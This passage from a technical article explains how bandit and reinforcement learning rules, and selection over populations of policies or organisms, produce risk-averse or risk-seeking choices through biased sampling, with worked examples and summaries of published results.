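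They also found that the bias weakens when adaptation is slower, less precise or more forgetful. If the learner has to pull the risky lever ten times before judging it, its chance of still choosing that lever after 100 draws rises from 8% to 15%. But this patience increases losses when the lever is bad. A lever with only a 30% chance of winning loses 0.4 points per pull on average. The original learner gives up on it after an average of 2.5 pulls and loses an average of 1 point, while the patient one loses at least 4 on average. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* concerns the learner's own habits, but a later summary, *Hot Stove Effect*, points out that friends and bosses can also restore the missing experience by exposing people to activities they would otherwise have avoided.

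### A theorem about epsilon-greedy

Epsilon-greedy gives disappointing options a second chance, because it sometimes picks at random. The main theorem of Haupt and Narayanan shows that this does not remove the preference. It has three conditions:

- The probability of exploring in round t, written εₜ, falls to zero, but the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is infinite. A rate of 1/t satisfies both requirements. A rate of 1/t² falls too fast, since its sum is only about 1.6 and the learner soon stops exploring altogether.
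- One option beats all the others, by a higher mean or by second-order dominance, and always pays the same amount. The theorem sets this amount to zero, but adding a constant to every payoff changes none of the learner's choices.
- The payoffs of all other options have continuous distributions that are symmetric around their means. The earlier version of the paper by Haupt and Narayanan adds that the result also holds for payoffs of +1 and −1.

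Under these conditions epsilon-greedy is perfectly risk-averse, so the probability that it chooses the sure option tends to one. The condition on exploration is not unusual, since Haupt and Narayanan note that an epsilon-greedy learner must meet both parts of it to be a no-regret algorithm.

#### The proof

The safe lever's average is always 0, so the learner's preference depends only on the sign of X, the running total of the risky lever. A random pick selects each lever half the time. While X is above zero, the learner pulls the risky lever with probability 1 − εₜ/2, and X moves in almost every round. While X is below zero, the learner pulls it only with probability εₜ/2, and X rarely moves. The sign of X affects only how often X moves, since each move is equally likely to be up or down.

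Because the exploration probabilities add up to infinity, X never stops moving for good, and its distribution spreads without limit. In late rounds X is therefore rarely close to zero, and it usually last crossed zero many rounds ago. If that crossing happened τ rounds ago and X is now positive, X has moved almost τ times without falling to zero. A symmetric continuous random walk stays positive for n steps with a probability of about 1/√(πn), which is 5.6% for 100 steps and 0.56% for 10,000. A negative X easily stays negative for τ rounds because it takes so few steps. As τ grows, the probability that X is positive goes to zero. The chance of a random pick also goes to zero, so the probability of choosing the safe lever goes to one.

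The difference in speed matters even if exploration never fades. Suppose the learner always explores in 10% of rounds, so X moves in 95% of rounds when it is positive and in 5% when it is negative. A random walk's typical distance from its start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so positive totals are typically √19, or about 4.4, times as far from zero as negative ones. But each pull adds 0 on average, so the expected value of X is 0 in every round. Positive totals must therefore be about 4.4 times less common than negative ones, which means X is above zero in about 19% of runs. Including random picks, the learner chooses the risky lever 22% of the time in the long run. By Haupt and Narayanan's definition, it is risk-averse but not perfectly so.

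### Simulations and unequal means

Haupt and Narayanan simulated epsilon-greedy with an exploration rate of 1/t, repeating each experiment 100 times. When the learner could choose between a sure 0, a payoff spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and one spread evenly between −1 and 1, it quickly settled on the sure 0. It also favoured a sure 0.5 over a payoff between −1 and 2. When they removed the sure option and offered three payoffs with different spreads around zero, the learner chose the narrowest most often and the widest least often, but did not settle completely on any one.

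One of their tests relaxes the symmetry condition by comparing a sure 10 with an exponentially distributed payoff, which is usually small and occasionally very large. The learner again chose the sure amount. Haupt and Narayanan give the exponential distribution a rate of 10, which would make its mean 0.1, but they also describe the two options as equal in expectation, which implies a mean of 10. The test is evidence of risk aversion only if the mean was 10.

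The experiment with a sure 0 and a better risky option, whose payoffs lie between −1 and 1.2, also included a third option that always pays −1. After 1,000 steps the learner still chose the sure 0 more than half the time, giving up 0.1 points on average whenever it did.

This is compatible with the learner finding the better option in the end. Their proof relies on the learner trying every option infinitely often, so that each average converges to the true mean. Once the risky option's average stays within 0.1 of its true value of 0.1, it remains above 0 and the learner prefers that option. When the means are equal, the average still converges to the true mean, but the choice depends only on which side of 0 the average lies, so an estimate of −0.0001 leads to the same choice as an estimate of −1.

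Exploration at a rate of 1/t makes the correction very slow. With three options, the expected number of random tries of the risky one is about 2.5 in the first 1,000 rounds and only 4.8 in the first million. Each try adds 0.1 on average, so a learner whose running total for that option is −0.5 needs at least five more tries on average to get back to zero. Doubling the experiment's length would do little for a learner that had a bad start, whereas a higher exploration rate would help at once.

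### Optimal learners and skewed payoffs

Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) shows that the preference doesn't require a crude learning algorithm. In its model, someone who is indifferent to risk and learns optimally can still end up favouring a guaranteed payoff over a symmetrically distributed one with the same mean.

A three-round version of the lever problem shows how this can happen. The learner doesn't know the risky lever's chance of winning and initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. It should then estimate that chance at ⅔ after one win, ⅓ after one loss and ½ after one of each. Its best policy is to try the risky lever first, continue after a win and switch permanently to the safe lever after a loss. Under the learner's own beliefs, this policy earns ⅓ of a point on average, compared with zero for always playing safe.

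Now suppose the lever is in fact fair. Half of these learners lose the first pull and choose the safe lever in both remaining rounds. Half of the others lose the second pull, after which the levers look equally good to them. If they then toss a coin, five-eighths of all learners choose the safe lever in the last round. They have made no mistake, because trying a lever that looks bad lowers their expected reward in that round, and with so few rounds left, the information would not make up for the loss.

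*Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* finds that risk seeking can also emerge when the uncertain option is negatively skewed, meaning that it usually yields a little more than its average and occasionally much less. One example is the gamble from the first section that wins 1 nine times out of ten and otherwise loses 9. After one pull, 90% of purely greedy learners pull again, compared with 50% for the +1 or −1 lever. After six pulls, 53% have not yet lost and are still pulling.

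This simple learner's risk seeking does not last. After seven pulls, fewer than half of learners still choose the risky lever, and after 100 about 13% do, which is still more than the 8% for the symmetric lever. Reversing the gamble, so that it usually loses 1 and occasionally wins 9, makes 90% of learners abandon it after the first pull. Haupt and Narayanan's exponential payoff is also skewed in this direction, so their simulation does not test the case where one would expect risk seeking.

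*Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* also predicts that information about forgone payoffs increases risk taking, which agrees with experiments on people. One would expect this from the full-feedback test in the first section.

### Sampling less without stopping

The theory so far describes learners that avoid a disappointing option, at least for long stretches. Often, though, a poor impression only reduces contact. Denrell gives the example of a firm that prefers graduates of one university but hires a few from another when it cannot fill its posts. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* proves that the bias remains in such cases.

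In Denrell's illustration, a learner observes two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, the learner takes ten more samples; otherwise it takes one more. It then averages all the payoffs it has seen. The final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative for about 59% of learners.

This happens because later payoffs dilute a good start much more than a bad one, although the two are equally likely. If the first two payoffs average +1, they sum to 2. The learner then adds ten payoffs with an expected sum of 0, so the expected final average is 2/12, or ⅙. If the first two average −1, the learner adds only one more payoff, and the expected final average is −⅔.

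For a learner that takes k payoffs at first, then h more after a positive average or l more after a negative one, the bias is

−σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. The bias is proportional to σ, so with a standard deviation of 5 it grows to −0.705. This is how a biased belief turns into a risk preference: if two options have equal means and the learner samples both in this way, the more variable one ends up with the lower estimate on average.

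The formula also covers learners that sample an option more after a disappointing result. In that case l is greater than h, and the bias is positive and larger for the more variable option. For example, an inspector who retests only the products that fail will tend to overrate erratic ones. Denrell proves that, for any payoff distribution, the bias is negative if the second sample grows with the first average and positive if it shrinks.

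#### Fixed steps

The same result holds for a learner that moves its estimate a fixed fraction b of the way towards each new payoff, which gives recent payoffs more weight. But fixed steps undermine the guarantee that epsilon-greedy finds the best option when means are unequal. That guarantee depends on weighting all past payoffs equally, and with fixed steps the estimate never settles. For the earlier option with payoffs between −1 and 1.2, if b is 0.1, the estimate fluctuates around 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.15 even after endless sampling, so it keeps falling below 0. If exploration fades, the learner then waits longer and longer before trying the option again. In the long run it chooses the sure 0 nearly all the time, although the other option is better.

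#### Bayesian learners

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over an option's possible means, called the prior, and updates it by the rules of probability. It gives a small sample little weight, but Denrell shows that this removes the problem only on average. Across many options drawn from the prior, the average belief equals the average true mean, however the learner chooses its sample sizes. This is because a learner that could predict that further evidence would raise its estimate should already have raised it.

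Yet most Bayesian learners end up with a belief below the prior mean when good early results lead to larger samples and both the prior and the payoffs are normally distributed. Denrell simulated learners who saw two payoffs, then ten more if those were good and one more if not. The true means came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The share of learners who ended with a negative belief was 53.4% when the payoff variance was 1 and 57.7% when it was 5.

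All of these learners know that only half of the options have a negative mean. Their beliefs are correct on average because the negative ones come from small samples and are therefore moderate, while the positive ones come from larger samples and can be more extreme. But a choice between the option and a sure 0 depends only on the sign of the belief, so a risk-neutral population with these beliefs would choose the sure 0 more than half the time.

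### Bias in adaptively collected averages

Statisticians have also studied this phenomenon. In clinical trials and website tests, researchers often assign more participants to the variants that look promising and later report each variant's average. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that under two conditions these averages are too low in expectation for every variant, including the best. First, other things being equal, a higher average never makes the procedure less likely to sample a variant. Second, when the procedure does not pick a variant, that variant's past results do not affect which of the others it picks.

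The bias appears after only three rounds. Suppose two options each pay 1 or 0 with equal chance. A researcher samples both once and then samples the leader again, or the first option if they are tied. Each option's average then has an expected value of 0.4375 instead of 0.5.

Nie and colleagues simulated a choice between two normally distributed options with means of 1 and 0.75. After eight rounds, the bias was −0.25 for an epsilon-greedy procedure that explored 10% of the time and −0.29 for a purely greedy one. In long runs, the epsilon-greedy bias practically vanished, but the greedy procedure still had a bias of −0.2 after 1,000 rounds because it had stopped sampling the option it rejected.

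Epsilon-greedy's risk preference does not vanish. As the calculation for 10% exploration showed, the learner keeps choosing the safe lever 78% of the time when the means are equal. Its estimates become accurate, but the small errors that remain are still negative more often than positive.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula for the bias of an option's average:

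bias = −Cov(average, number of samples) / E[number of samples].

When the procedure samples an option more often in runs where its average is high, the covariance is positive, so the bias is negative. As a two-round check, suppose a learner pulls the +1 or −1 lever once and pulls it again only after a win. The final average is −1 in half of the runs, 0 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter, so its expected value is −0.25. The covariance is 0.375 and the expected number of pulls is 1.5, which also gives −0.375/1.5 = −0.25.

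The sum of the payoffs has no such bias. Shin and colleagues prove that the expected total from an option equals its true mean times the expected number of samples. In the two-round example, the total is −1, 0 or 2, with an expected value of 0. The bias enters when the learner divides each run's total by the number of pulls, because that number also depends on luck.

Shin and colleagues consider the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading, because the paper's result concerns a fixed option at a fixed time. Stopping an experiment when results look good, or reporting the option that came out best, pushes the average up instead. If a researcher samples an option that pays 1 or 0 with equal chance until the first 1 appears, the expected average is 0.69. Shin and colleagues also prove that the average of the option reported as best is always too high in expectation under lil'UCB, an algorithm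 that searches for the best option and stops when one is clearly ahead.

Both biases occur in the greedy lever example. The risky lever's average is too low across all runs, but too high, at about +0.12, in the 8% of runs where the learner is still pulling it after 100 draws. A designer who inspects the option a system currently uses may therefore find that the system overrates it, even though the system has underrated the options it dropped.

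A negative bias does not always make a learner risk-averse either. According to Shin and colleagues, averages are biased downwards at any fixed time under epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling (which picks options according to the probability that they are best) and upper confidence bound algorithms (which add an optimism bonus to options they have tried little). Yet Haupt and Narayanan prove that a large enough bonus makes epsilon-greedy risk-neutral, because it brings the learner back to the neglected option. In one of their simulations, an unbiased estimate produced a preference for the risky option. A learner's risk preference therefore depends on the bias of its estimates, how they vary and how it turns them into choices.

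### When bad surprises count double

The learners above treat good and bad payoffs alike once they have seen them. The first section described an exception, a learner that takes larger steps after bad surprises than after good ones. If those steps are twice as large, its estimate for the lever that pays +1 or −1 settles around −⅓.

This value depends on the spread of the payoffs. A lever that pays +10 or −10 gets an estimate of about −3⅓, and in general a lever that pays s above or below its mean gets an estimate s/3 below that mean. The learner rates a +1 or −1 lever above a sure 0 only if the chance of winning is greater than ⅔, which is equivalent to an average payoff above ⅓. Under the hot stove effect, by contrast, a learner that averages its payoffs and keeps exploring will eventually accept any lever with a positive mean. More data do not correct the bias of the learner with unequal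 steps, because its update rule moves the estimate toward a value below the mean. Smaller steps in the same proportion only reduce the fluctuation around −⅓.

If good surprises count double instead, the estimate settles around +⅓ and the learner overrates the risky lever. The hot stove effect works against this bias. With plenty of exploration, the learner mostly chooses the risky lever, but if exploration fades, a run of losses can still push the estimate below zero and leave it there for a very long time.

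There is a good case for calling the preference an objective. The value −⅓ is the number that minimises the expected squared error when shortfalls count double:

½(1 − V)² + ½ × 2(−1 − V)².

Anyone who knows the payoffs and their odds can calculate this risk aversion without simulating a learner. It doesn't depend on which lever the learner tried first, and it persists under full feedback, as the first section explained. Treating the system as having a risk-averse goal is a good way to predict its choices.

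The case for calling it a process is that the rule reacts to any variation in the signal. Suppose a lever's true reward is always 0, but a faulty sensor reports +1 or −1 with equal chance. The learner also values this lever at −⅓, although pulling it carries no risk to the designer. A designer who wanted to guard against real losses would not want this, though a variance penalty calculated from the same reports would have the same fault.

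The question matters most when someone wants to remove the preference. Extra exploration corrects underestimates caused by too little data, but with unequal steps it only brings the estimate closer to −⅓. Making the steps equal removes this part of the preference, but the learner still needs enough exploration to overcome the hot stove effect.

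## Selection by accumulated reward: learning rules and populations of policies

A system that selects on accumulated rewards, without estimating averages, is often not risk-neutral. The sum of an option's rewards is unbiased even when their average is biased, but the system still has to compare that sum with others, and the comparison can favour either safe or risky options.

### Roth-Erev learning

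Economists use a rule named after Alvin Roth and Ido Erev to explain how people learn in laboratory experiments. Each option's weight is its starting value plus every reward it has earned. The learner chooses each option with a probability equal to its share of the total weight Q. Rewards can't be negative, since a weight could then fall below zero. Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one scheme for assigning patients to treatments in clinical trials works the same way. Each new patient draws a ball from an urn, the colour determines the treatment, and if the treatment succeeds, the doctors add another ball of that colour.

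Suppose the safe option has a share p of the total weight. If the learner picks it and receives a reward r, its share rises by

(1 − p) × r/(Q + r).

If the learner picks the other option and receives r, the safe option's share falls by p × r/(Q + r). The reward appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so doubling it less than doubles the fall. The function r/(Q + r) is concave in r, and Aletti, May and Secchi use this concavity in *A Central Limit Theorem, and related results* (2008) to calculate how far the shares drift.

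Suppose a safe option always pays 1 and a risky one pays 0 or 2 with equal chance. When Q is 10, the factor r/(Q + r) is 0.0909 for the sure reward. For the risky option it is 0 or 0.1667, which averages 0.0833. The safe option therefore gains about 9% more from each choice than the risky one, although both add 1 to the total weight on average. When Q is 1,000, the difference is only 0.1%.

Averaged over both options, the safe option's share rises by p(1 − p)/((Q + 1)(Q + 2)) per round. With equal shares and a Q of 10, this is about 0.19 percentage points. The learner collects 1 point per round on average, so Q grows steadily and the drift shrinks with the square of the number of rounds. The drift's sum over all future rounds is finite, so most of the risk aversion develops early.

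#### Where the learner ends up

Aletti, May and Secchi (2009), *A functional equation whose unknown is P([0,1]) valued* gives the exact distribution of the final, long-run shares when the options have equal means and each pays either nothing or a fixed amount. Under this formula, when the safe option pays 1 and the risky option pays 0 or 2, the risky option's final share is 2U/(1 + U), where U follows a beta distribution. The first parameter of that distribution is half the risky option's starting weight, and the second is the safe option's starting weight. The table gives the average final share for several starting weights.

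| Starting weight of each option | Average final share of the risky option |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% |
| 1 | 43% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 50 | 49.8% |

With very small starting weights, the first reward above zero practically determines which option the learner keeps choosing. In each round up to that reward, the learner has a one-half chance of picking the safe option and committing to it, a one-quarter chance of picking the risky option, winning and committing to that instead, and a one-quarter chance of receiving nothing and trying again. Safe commitments are therefore twice as common as risky ones, and the average share of the risky option cannot fall below one third in this example.

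Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the starting weights by ten. A designer who changes the units of the reward but not the starting weights therefore also changes how cautious the system becomes.

Individual learners differ much more than these averages suggest. With starting weights of 1, about 23% end up choosing the risky option less than a tenth of the time, and about 10% choose it more than nine tenths of the time. Aletti and colleagues prove that, when the means are equal, the final share has zero probability of equalling any particular value, so learners don't settle completely on either option. Averaged over all runs, learners with starting weights of 1 choose the safe option about 57% of the time in the long run, whereas epsilon-greedy with fading exploration comes to choose it almost always.

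#### When one option is better

If the means differ, the better option's share tends to one, whatever the spread. A correct proof took some time. Rustichini (1999) claimed this result in *Optimal properties of stimulus response learning models*, but Hopkins and Posch explain that the proof relied on a theorem that does not apply. The theorem requires an equation describing the average motion to lead to the best option from every starting point. The equation does not lead there from a state in which the learner never picks that option, and a random process could conceivably get stuck in that state even if it started elsewhere.

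In *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning*, Beggs (2005) closed this gap for a single learner by showing that the process cannot settle on an inferior option. Beggs also showed that when all players in a game learn this way, they eliminate dominated strategies. Aletti and colleagues later extended the single-learner result to rewards that can be zero, as they often are in gambles.

The learner keeps returning to a neglected option because that option's weight never falls. If the other option earns 1 per round, the total weight after n rounds is roughly n, so the probability of choosing the neglected option shrinks roughly as 1/n. These probabilities have an infinite sum, the same condition epsilon-greedy needs to keep exploring.

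A small change can remove this protection. Hopkins and Posch discuss a variant by the economist Brian Arthur that rescales all weights after each round n so that they add up to nC, where C is a constant. In their example, one option always gives a reward of 2 and the other always gives 1. Rescaling lowers the neglected option's weight as well as its share of the total. If the learner keeps choosing the worse option, the probability of trying the better one shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/C). When C is below 1, the sum of these probabilities is finite, and the learner can settle on the worse option.

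Even the original rule can take very long to find the best option. On average, each weight grows at a percentage rate proportional to its option's mean reward. If a risky option pays 1.1 on average and a safe one always pays 1, the risky option's percentage growth rate is only 10% higher. The risky option's weight must then grow about 2,000-fold for the ratio of risky to safe weight to double. An early advantage for the safe option can therefore last through any realistic experiment, though the theorem guarantees that it eventually disappears.

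*Reinforcement Learning with Foregone Payoff Information in Normal Form Games* (Funai, 2019) studies learners with full feedback, which also add the rewards of the options they did not choose. Under certain conditions, their choice probabilities become proportional to the options' expected rewards. They then choose the safe 1 and the risky 0 or 2 equally often, so the long-run preference for the safe option disappears. But they also lose the tendency to concentrate on the better option. If the risky option had a mean of 1.1, it would receive only 52% of the choices.

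### Linear rules

John Cross proposed a rule in 1973 that avoids the concave response. The learner stores only its choice probabilities, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If it chooses an option that has probability p and receives r, that probability rises by (1 − p)r. If it chooses the other option and receives r, the probability falls by pr. The expected movement in one round is

p(1 − p) × (the option's mean reward − the other option's mean reward).

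This expression contains no measure of spread. When the means are equal, the expected movement is zero whatever the variances, so Oyarzun and Sarin classify the rule as risk-neutral.

The rule is risk-neutral only on average across runs. Suppose a safe option always pays ½, a risky one pays 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the learner starts with a probability of ½ of choosing each. The first time the risky option pays 1, the learner's probability of choosing it jumps to 1 and stays there. Each time the learner chooses the safe option, its probability of choosing the risky one halves. About 29% of learners never try the risky option. Half of all learners settle permanently on the safe option and half on the risky one.

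The 29% figure would be the same if the risky option gave a reward of 1 every time, since these learners never see its rewards. A learner that is neutral towards spread can therefore still fail to find the option with the highest mean. Oyarzun and Sarin consider slow versions of such rules, which make only a small fraction of each adjustment. With small enough steps, the learner settles on the better option with a probability as close to one as the designer wishes.

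### Which rules favour the safest option

Roth-Erev and Cross learning are two members of a large family of rules that respond directly to the latest reward. Oyarzun and Sarin work out exactly which members increase the expected probability of choosing the safest options in every environment. A rule has this property if and only if it meets two conditions:

- If all options have the same distribution of rewards, the expected choice probabilities do not change. Oyarzun and Sarin call such a rule impartial.
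- When the learner chooses one option, the new probability of each other option is a convex function of the reward it received. A convex function curves upwards, so its average rises when its input becomes more spread out.

The first condition lets us calculate a safe option's expected gain by comparing what happens when the learner picks another option with what would happen if that option paid the safe option's rewards. The second condition means the safe option keeps more of its probability, on average, when the chosen option's rewards are more spread out.

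Roth-Erev learning with weights of 5 and 5 illustrates this. After choosing the risky option, the learner chooses the safe one next with probability 5/10 or 5/12, which averages 45.8%. Had the risky option paid a sure 1, the probability would be 5/11, or 45.5%. This small difference produces the preference for the safe option. The Cross rule's response to the reward is linear, so its expected movement is zero.

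A learner whose response is concave for the chosen option gives an option less probability, on average, if that option's rewards become riskier while everything else stays the same. Oyarzun and Sarin show that rules with only this property do not generally settle on the safest option, even if they learn slowly.

#### From learning rules to utility functions

The long-run outcome also depends on whether a rule keeps responding to spread. Oyarzun and Sarin's convergence theorem requires that this response, in proportion to the current probabilities, does not shrink towards zero. Roth-Erev learning can fail this requirement because its steps keep getting smaller. If a rule meets the requirement, a slow version of it will, with high probability, eventually choose only the safest options.

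One remedy for Roth-Erev learning is to rescale the weights after every round so that they always sum to a fixed number S. Oyarzun and Sarin show that a slow version of this rule behaves in the long run like an expected utility maximiser with the utility function −1/(S + x), where x is a strictly positive reward. S thus sets the degree of risk aversion. Such a maximiser would value an even chance of 1 or 3, which averages 2, as highly as a sure 1.92 if S is 10, or a sure 1.67 if S is 1. As S approaches zero, the equivalent sure amount falls to 1.5, the harmonic mean of 1 and 3.

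James March used another rule of this type in simulations he published in 1996. Under "fractional adjustment", a reward x multiplies the probability of the unchosen option by (1 − α) to the power x, where α lies between 0 and 1. Oyarzun and Sarin show that the slow version ends up choosing like someone with constant absolute risk aversion, whose wealth does not affect how much they would give up to avoid a given gamble. An even chance of 0 or 2 is worth a sure 0.95 when α is 0.1, but only 0.68 when α is 0.5.

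They also prove more generally that, for any continuous utility function, there is a learning rule whose slow version will very probably come to choose the option with the highest expected utility. One such rule replaces the reward x in the Cross rule with its utility, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In *Mean and variance responsive learning*, Oyarzun and Sarin find that a rule must contain a quadratic transformation of the reward to respond specifically to variance.

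A designer who replaces rewards with utilities chooses an objective-level risk preference. Someone who fixes the total weight at 10, perhaps just to keep the learner responsive, also gets a risk preference, given by the utility function −1/(10 + x), but it is learning-induced because they didn't choose it.

### Gains and losses

March simulated three classes of learning models popular in psychology, and Burgos did a similar exercise in 2002. Oyarzun and Sarin report that in most of March's simulations and most of Burgos's, learners chose a risk-free option more often than a risky one when the rewards were gains.

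The generality of this finding depends on the model. Fractional adjustment over gains meets both of Oyarzun and Sarin's conditions, so its preference for the safest option holds for every pair of gains that their ordering can rank. In March's "weighted return" model, by contrast, the learner updates its estimate of each option in fixed steps and chooses options in proportion to these estimates. This model is not impartial. If all options pay the same sure amount, but the learner underestimates one and overestimates the rest, it becomes more likely to choose the underestimated one, whichever option it picks next. Oyarzun and Sarin conclude that, whatever the simulations found, learners like this would not favour the safe option in some other choices between safe and risky options.

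Learning from losses can favour the risky option instead. In March's fractional adjustment model for losses, choosing an option and losing an amount y multiplies that option's probability by (1 − α)^y. If α is 0.5, a sure loss of 1 halves the probability of the safe option each time the learner chooses it. A risky option that loses 0 or 2 with equal chance keeps either all or a quarter of its probability, an average of 62.5% compared with 50% for the safe option. If the learner starts with a probability of ½ for each option, its probability of choosing the safe one falls by about 3 percentage points on average in the first round.

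The same curvature thus produces caution over gains and risk taking over losses. An option's probability cannot rise above one after a very large gain or fall below zero after a very large loss, so the extreme outcomes of a gamble have less effect than their size would suggest, and in both cases the good and bad results no longer cancel out.

But the rule for losses has a separate effect that weakens the preference for risk. Every choice leads to a loss or at best to nothing, so the learner moves away from whatever it has just chosen. Oyarzun and Sarin show that the rule is not impartial, meaning choice probabilities shift even if all options have the same losses. In the example, the two effects balance when the learner chooses the safe option about 46% of the time. Unlike a learner with gains, which eventually commits to one option, a learner with losses keeps switching and shows only a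 mild preference for the gamble.

This pattern resembles the finding that people often avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses, but in the model it arises without any psychological attitude to gains or losses. It also depends on where the designer puts zero. Adding 3 to every reward in the example turns losses of 0, 1 and 2 into gains of 3, 2 and 1. This replaces the mild preference for risk with a preference for safety, although the choice is the same.

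### Keeping the best or dropping the worst

A designer can run many policies, add up each one's rewards, and keep some of the policies, instead of adjusting one learner's probabilities. Suppose 50 policies in a population of 100 are safe and score 0. The other 50 are risky, and by chance 25 score +1 and 25 score −1. The average score is 0 for both types.

If the designer keeps the top 25, all survivors are risky. If the designer drops only the bottom 25, the survivors are the 50 safe policies and the 25 lucky risky ones, so two thirds of them are safe. Only the cut-off differs between the two cases.

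| Policies kept | Safe survivors | Risky survivors | Risky share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 25 | 0 | 25 | 100% |
| Top 40 | 15 | 25 | 63% |
| Top 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Top 75 | 50 | 25 | 33% |
| Top 90 | 50 | 40 | 44% |

Only risky policies can finish at the very top or bottom of the ranking. Keeping only the top few policies therefore favours risky ones, while removing only the bottom few favours safe ones. In this symmetric example, keeping exactly half of the population favours neither.

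Repeating the selection strengthens its effect. Suppose the designer drops the bottom quarter in every round, refills the population with copies of the survivors, and scores everyone afresh. The risky share falls from a half to a third in the first round, then by a third of its value in each later round, reaching 22% after two rounds and less than 1% after ten. If the designer instead keeps only the top quarter, the safe policies are gone after one round.

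Neither procedure has found better policies. The survivors of the strict cut-off scored +1 each, but their expected score in the next round is 0, the same as for the policies they replaced.

#### More trials

Scoring each policy over more trials does not reduce the role of luck when the means are exactly equal and the safe policies never vary. After 101 trials, a risky policy's average score is usually within 0.2 of zero, but half of the risky policies still have averages above zero and half have averages below it. A ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so the top quarter still consists almost entirely of risky policies.

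More trials do help when policies differ in expected reward. Suppose each risky policy wins 1 with probability 40% and otherwise loses 1, for a mean of −0.2. After one trial, about 20 of the 50 have won, and they take 20 of the top 25 places ahead of safe policies that are better on average. After 100 trials, only about one of the 50 still has a positive total, and nearly all survivors are safe.

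Policies usually also differ in skill. Suppose the expected rewards within each type follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the risky policies also have normally distributed luck with a standard deviation of 1 per trial. If the designer keeps the top 10% after one trial, about 90% of the survivors are risky. If the designer instead averages rewards over 100 trials, this share falls to 51%, because averaging reduces the standard deviation of luck to 0.1 and selection then depends mostly on skill. Longer testing therefore weakens the effect to the extent that the policies differ in something other than luck.

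All of this assumes that each policy's luck is independent of the others'. If every risky policy depends on the same coin toss, all 50 finish at the top after heads and at the bottom after tails, so keeping the top 25 leaves either only risky policies or only safe ones. Longer testing still helps if the coin is tossed again for each trial, but adding more policies to the same test does not.

### Selection by number of offspring

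Biological selection also acts on realised totals, since the composition of the next generation depends on how many offspring individuals actually leave. The Roth-Erev urn models such a population if each ball stands for an individual that reproduces when drawn. More generally, Hopkins and Posch show that the learner's choice probabilities follow, on average, a version of the replicator dynamics, the equations used in evolutionary game theory to describe how the shares of competing types change.

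In a population of 11 individuals competing for a fixed number of places in the next generation, ten leave exactly one offspring each. If the eleventh also leaves exactly one, it contributes 1/11, or 9.1%, of all offspring. If it leaves 0 or 2 with equal chance, its share is 0 or 2/12, an average of 8.3%. These numbers match those for the Roth-Erev learner with a Q of 10, because an individual's offspring also increase the total used to calculate its share. In a population of 1,001, the average share from leaving 0 or 2 is only 0.1% lower than the share from leaving exactly one.

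When individuals' risks are independent, the disadvantage is roughly the variance in offspring number divided by the population size, so rare, large gambles can matter even in fairly large populations. An individual with a 1% chance of leaving 100 offspring, and otherwise none, leaves one on average. In the population of 11, its expected contribution is 0.9%, a tenth of a safe individual's. In the population of 1,001, it is still 9% below a safe individual's. If its success depends instead on 100 independent gambles, each worth a hundredth as much, the variance falls by a factor of 100 and the disadvantage in the larger population is again about 0.1%.

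This mechanism has two weaknesses as an explanation of risk aversion. It is strongest in small populations, where chance also has the greatest effect on every trait. The gambler in the group of 11 loses 0.8 percentage points on average, but its contribution in any one generation is either 0 or 16.7%. The risky type's disadvantage also depends on competition for limited places. If the population can grow freely, safe and risky individuals both have one expected offspring, so neither type has an advantage in expected numbers.

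#### Shared risks

A larger population gives no protection if a drought or an epidemic hits all gamblers at once. Growth then compounds from one generation to the next, and the population that grows fastest in the long run contains both cautious and bold individuals.

The coin game from the second section also applies to a population. Each individual either leaves one offspring for certain or gambles, and the number of gamblers is multiplied by 1.5 in a good year and by 0.6 in a bad one. If a fraction F of the population gambles, the population grows like the wealth of a player who stakes a fraction F, even though no individual divides a stake. Growth is therefore fastest when a quarter of the population gambles.

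*Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2023) examines which attitudes to risk would produce such mixtures. In the fastest-growing population, the boldest individuals value a shared risk at its arithmetic mean and the most cautious at its harmonic mean. In the example, these means are 1.05 and about 0.86. That population would contain no gamblers if the safe choice gave more than 1.05 offspring, and only gamblers if it gave less than about 0.86.

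Heller and Nehama find that a simple distribution of risk aversion produces behaviour close to that which maximises growth. Every individual has constant relative risk aversion, so their attitude to gambling a given percentage of their wealth doesn't depend on how wealthy they are. The coefficient of risk aversion is spread evenly across the population from 0 (risk-neutral) to 2. In the example, individuals with a coefficient below about 0.49 would gamble. They make up 24.7% of the population, almost exactly the 25% that maximises growth.

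The model therefore does not predict that selection makes everyone equally cautious. It also applies only to risks that affect many individuals at once, because independent risks nearly cancel out in a large population.

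## Experiments with people and animals

The previous two sections calculated risk preferences from known learning rules. In experiments with people and animals, the experimenter sees only the choices and has to infer whether they result from how the subject learns or from a like or dislike of risk itself.

### Partial and full feedback

In the usual experiment, a participant chooses between two unmarked buttons a hundred times or more, learning what each pays only from the results. One button gives a sure amount and the other is a gamble. With partial feedback, participants see only the payoff of the button they clicked, and with full feedback they see both. If the hot stove effect makes people avoid the gamble, they should choose it more often under full feedback, whereas if they simply dislike gambles, they should still avoid it.

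A hypothetical learner that remembers only the last payoff it saw from each button shows how large the effect could be. It clicks the button with the higher remembered payoff 90% of the time. The safe button pays 250, and the risky one pays 0 or 500 with equal chance. Under full feedback, this learner clicks the risky button half the time. Under partial feedback, it clicks it only 18% of the time, because a remembered 0 lasts for 20 rounds on average and a remembered 500 for about two.

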